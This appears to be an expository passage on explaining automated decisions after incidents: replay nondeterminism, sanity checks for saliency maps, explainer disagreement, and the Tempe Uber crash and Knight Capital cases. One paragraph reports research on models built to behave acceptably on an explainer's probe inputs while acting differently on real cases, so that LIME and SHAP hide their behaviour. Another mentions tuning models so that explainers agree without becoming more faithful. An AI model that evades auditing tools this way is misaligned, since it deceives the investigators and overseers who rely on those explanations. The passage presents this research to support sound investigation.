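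A saved heatmap is limited to the method, output and resolution chosen when it was made. On a 1920 by 1080 image, each cell of a 7 by 7 heatmap covers about 274 by 154 pixels, so a distant pedestrian and the shadow beside them may share a cell. If the heatmap explains the class "pedestrian", an investigator can't use it to find out why the planner kept the car in its lane. With the images and the model, the investigator can compute this heatmap and any other.

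For a network like ResNet-18, one compromise is to store the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer. At one byte per value, they take 25 KB per camera and frame, or 60 MB for eight cameras over 30 seconds. They are enough to compute a class activation map for any class afterwards, but not for occlusion or any other test that changes the image.

### Why a replay can differ from the original run

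Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and some programs combine the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so two runs on the same chip can differ in the last digits.

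Such differences matter when a score is close to a threshold. Tiny shifts in the scores changed some decisions of Abolfadl's converted fraud model. In a system with internal state, one changed decision can also affect later frames.

Moving to another chip adds further differences. Que and colleagues rebuilt one step of their perception system as an FPGA circuit, and its results differed from the GPU version's by at most 0.000026. Integer arithmetic can avoid the rounding problem, since the order of addition doesn't affect a sum of whole numbers. The 8-bit image network on their board gave exactly the same output as its simulation, but the complete system scored 29.88 out of 100 for accuracy on the board, while an 8-bit reference version with matching settings scored 31.43. An investigator who replayed a crash on the reference version would therefore sometimes see a map different from the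 one the car used.

Timing is harder to reproduce because a replay on a workstation doesn't have to meet the car's deadline for each frame. In 300,000 frames of the deadline tests with a stand-in workload, Que and colleagues' watchdog had to step in 421 times because the new output was late, or about once every 71 seconds at ten frames a second. A replay would produce a fresh map for each of those frames, and that map might show a pedestrian who was missing from the output the planner received. The log therefore has to record which output the planner used and whether it was stale.

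Investigators cannot count on the same delays happening again. On the worst GPU in the same study, the slowest run took 23.6 times as long as the median, although no other job was using that GPU. At that ratio, a step that normally takes 20 ms would take almost half a second.

Investigators can replay the decision from the log, feeding each stage the data it received at the time and comparing its output with the recorded one. Repeating the replay can also show whether a classification was a near tie. If 100 runs all classify an object as a bicycle, rounding probably did not determine the result. If 60 runs return "bicycle" and 40 return "unknown", the classification was a near tie.

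### Explanations logged live and explanations computed later

A live log shows what the explainer returned at the time, which investigators need to know if a person or system acted on it. If a monitor rejected a braking command because the heatmap highlighted the sky, that heatmap is part of the cause of the crash, and a better one computed afterwards cannot replace it. The same applies to a written explanation that a passenger read before deciding not to press the stop button.

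The live log has an advantage in a dispute because the company chose the explanation method before it knew about the crash, though the log doesn't prove that the explanation was faithful. Someone who computes an explanation afterwards knows the outcome and can try methods until one gives a convenient answer. An investigator can guard against this by writing down the method, baseline and settings before running anything.

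An explanation computed after a crash can be much more thorough than one computed in real time, and a second laboratory can repeat it. But it describes the replayed computation, so it is evidence about the crash only if the replay reproduces the logged output. If the car saved a small heatmap as well as the images, the investigator can recompute that heatmap too, and a match supports both the replay and the log.

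### Testing attributions as evidence

If an attribution would look the same for an untrained network, it cannot show what a trained one relied on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones.

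With random weights, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after the test had randomised many layers, and the ranking of the pixels by strength stayed similar. But once the test took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. With a black baseline, part of the picture always shows through, because dark pixels barely differ from the baseline and so score close to zero whatever the weights are. A jury could easily mistake the outline of a pedestrian in such a heatmap for proof that the network had recognised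 one.

Passing the tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. Patapati and colleagues cite later work in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that a driving model had not used. Failing is not always conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. An investigator should therefore run the test on the recorded model and the frames in question. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors, which are closer to what a car uses.

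#### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on several models. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image segments very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels.

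Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, and most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The methods define importance differently. The disagreement is not due to too few samples, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

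The data scientists had no reliable way to choose. In 86% of the responses in a second study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to having none. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. An investigator who made the same natural choice would be selecting the explanation that matched what they already expected.

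Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence that their explanations are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explainers agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. A company could use this method to make its explanations look consistent without making them more faithful.

Even a faithful attribution describes only the model. After a market crash, a high score for trading volume can show that a firm's model reacted to volume, but not that volume made prices fall. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the underlying data. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing attributions across many equally accurate models, because disagreement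 suggests that the scores are weak evidence about the data. This comparison doesn't help explain a particular order, since only one of those models placed it.

#### Models built to mislead an explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can build a model to mislead LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. A model can behave acceptably on those inputs and differently on real cases, so that the explanation describes only the acceptable behaviour. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend against such models, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) still lists manipulation among the known problems of local explanations. Replaying recorded inputs gives an investigator some protection, because the model's behaviour on those inputs is what matters.

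### When the parties have opposing interests

A company can produce a convenient explanation without building a deceptive model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may sue. In adversarial settings, the party that provides the explanation benefits if nobody can challenge the decision. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and, to some extent, the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation while still being defensible.

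Changing only the comparison data can change which input an explanation blames most for a decision. Suppose a trading model's sell signal is the sum of two inputs, volatility and the surplus of sell orders, which stood at 5 and 3 when the model sold. For a sum, an input's SHAP score is its value minus its average in the comparison data, so volatility gets the higher score unless its average exceeds the surplus's average by at least 2.

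| Comparison data | Average volatility | Average surplus | Score for volatility | Score for surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The same morning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both rows are correct Shapley values, so a firm that wants to blame an exceptional market can present the first, and its opponent can present the second.

Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in real data. Under a typical credit risk model, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Two diabetes models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even in those cases. On cancer data, the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a version trained on random labels.

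They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the related objection that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model.

Lawyers and other experts also see the conflict of interest, though they don't always consider it fatal. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European privacy law, participants said providers would not want to reveal more than necessary, but one thought a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve a conflict.

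Defenders of post-hoc methods have a stronger case when the investigator computes the explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) answers criticisms from medicine, including that knowing how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. This criticism matters much less to a crash investigator than to a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, because the investigator usually already knows that the output was wrong and wants to know how the model reached it.

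Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble an explanation method, and require only that the examiner design and run them. With a working replay, an attribution can suggest what to test, and the test then provides the evidence. If a heatmap is brightest on a shadow in front of a car that braked for no reason, the investigator can paint over the shadow with the colour of the road and run the frame again. If the car no longer brakes, and painting over other patches of the same size has no effect, the shadow mattered to that decision. GridDriver's planner could run ten thousand such edits in about five and a half minutes.

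### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators drew up from the car's log:

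| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
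| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it did not determine that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

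When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. After that second, avoiding the crash would still have required braking beyond those limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

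The NTSB found that the probable cause was the supervising employee's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and that Uber's weak safety management had contributed. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Police tests at the scene suggested that an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrian from far away.

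At most, an attribution might have shown which laser reflections made the classifier switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", which would have helped Uber's engineers improve it. It could not have revealed the discarded history or the one-second delay, because both were rules in ordinary code, and it would have provided no information about the phone.

A counterfactual explanation could even have been misleading. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help people get a better result next time from those that help them contest a past decision. "The car might have recognised her at a crosswalk" belongs to the first group, since it offers advice to pedestrians but leaves out the design flaw.

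After the crash, Uber ran the saved sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and no longer delayed braking. According to Uber, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber could not have run this test on a saved heatmap, because it needed the original inputs. The new version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

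Uber also carried out the replay and supplied the playback from which the NTSB built its timeline. By regulation, NTSB investigations have no adverse parties, which would make this a cooperative setting in Bordt and colleagues' terms, but Uber had a strong interest in the outcome. Investigators could check part of Uber's data against Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded the car's motion but kept only 8 to 15 seconds. A communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow down before the employee grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

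The log was so informative because the software worked in separate stages, each with readable output. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace in such systems than in end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They argue that both live and post-hoc explanations can help with the safety analysis of end-to-end driving. This is plausible, because if such a network had driven the Tempe car, the log might have held only images and steering commands. Investigators would then have needed attributions and altered replays to find out whether the network had detected the pedestrian.

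### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the software that sent its orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission set out the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last, and nobody checked. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg.

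Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the total. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second.

Investigators could establish this from the code on the servers, the history of its installation, and the records of orders and trades. They also found 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. The first went out at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. During the disruption, Knight's staff could see a huge position building in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. A label on each order naming the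 server and function that sent it would have helped them far more than a score for each input.

Knight's controls also failed. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the position exceeded it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC had brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

No trained model made these decisions, but an explainer that only alters inputs could still have been run on the router. It would have correctly singled out the flag, since switching it off would have kept Power Peg from running, but it would have missed the cause. The other seven servers handled orders with the same flag properly, so the fault lay in the installed code, which input attribution holds fixed. A replay could also have missed the fault. If an investigator had run the 212 orders through the version Knight believed it had installed,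 that version would have processed them all correctly.
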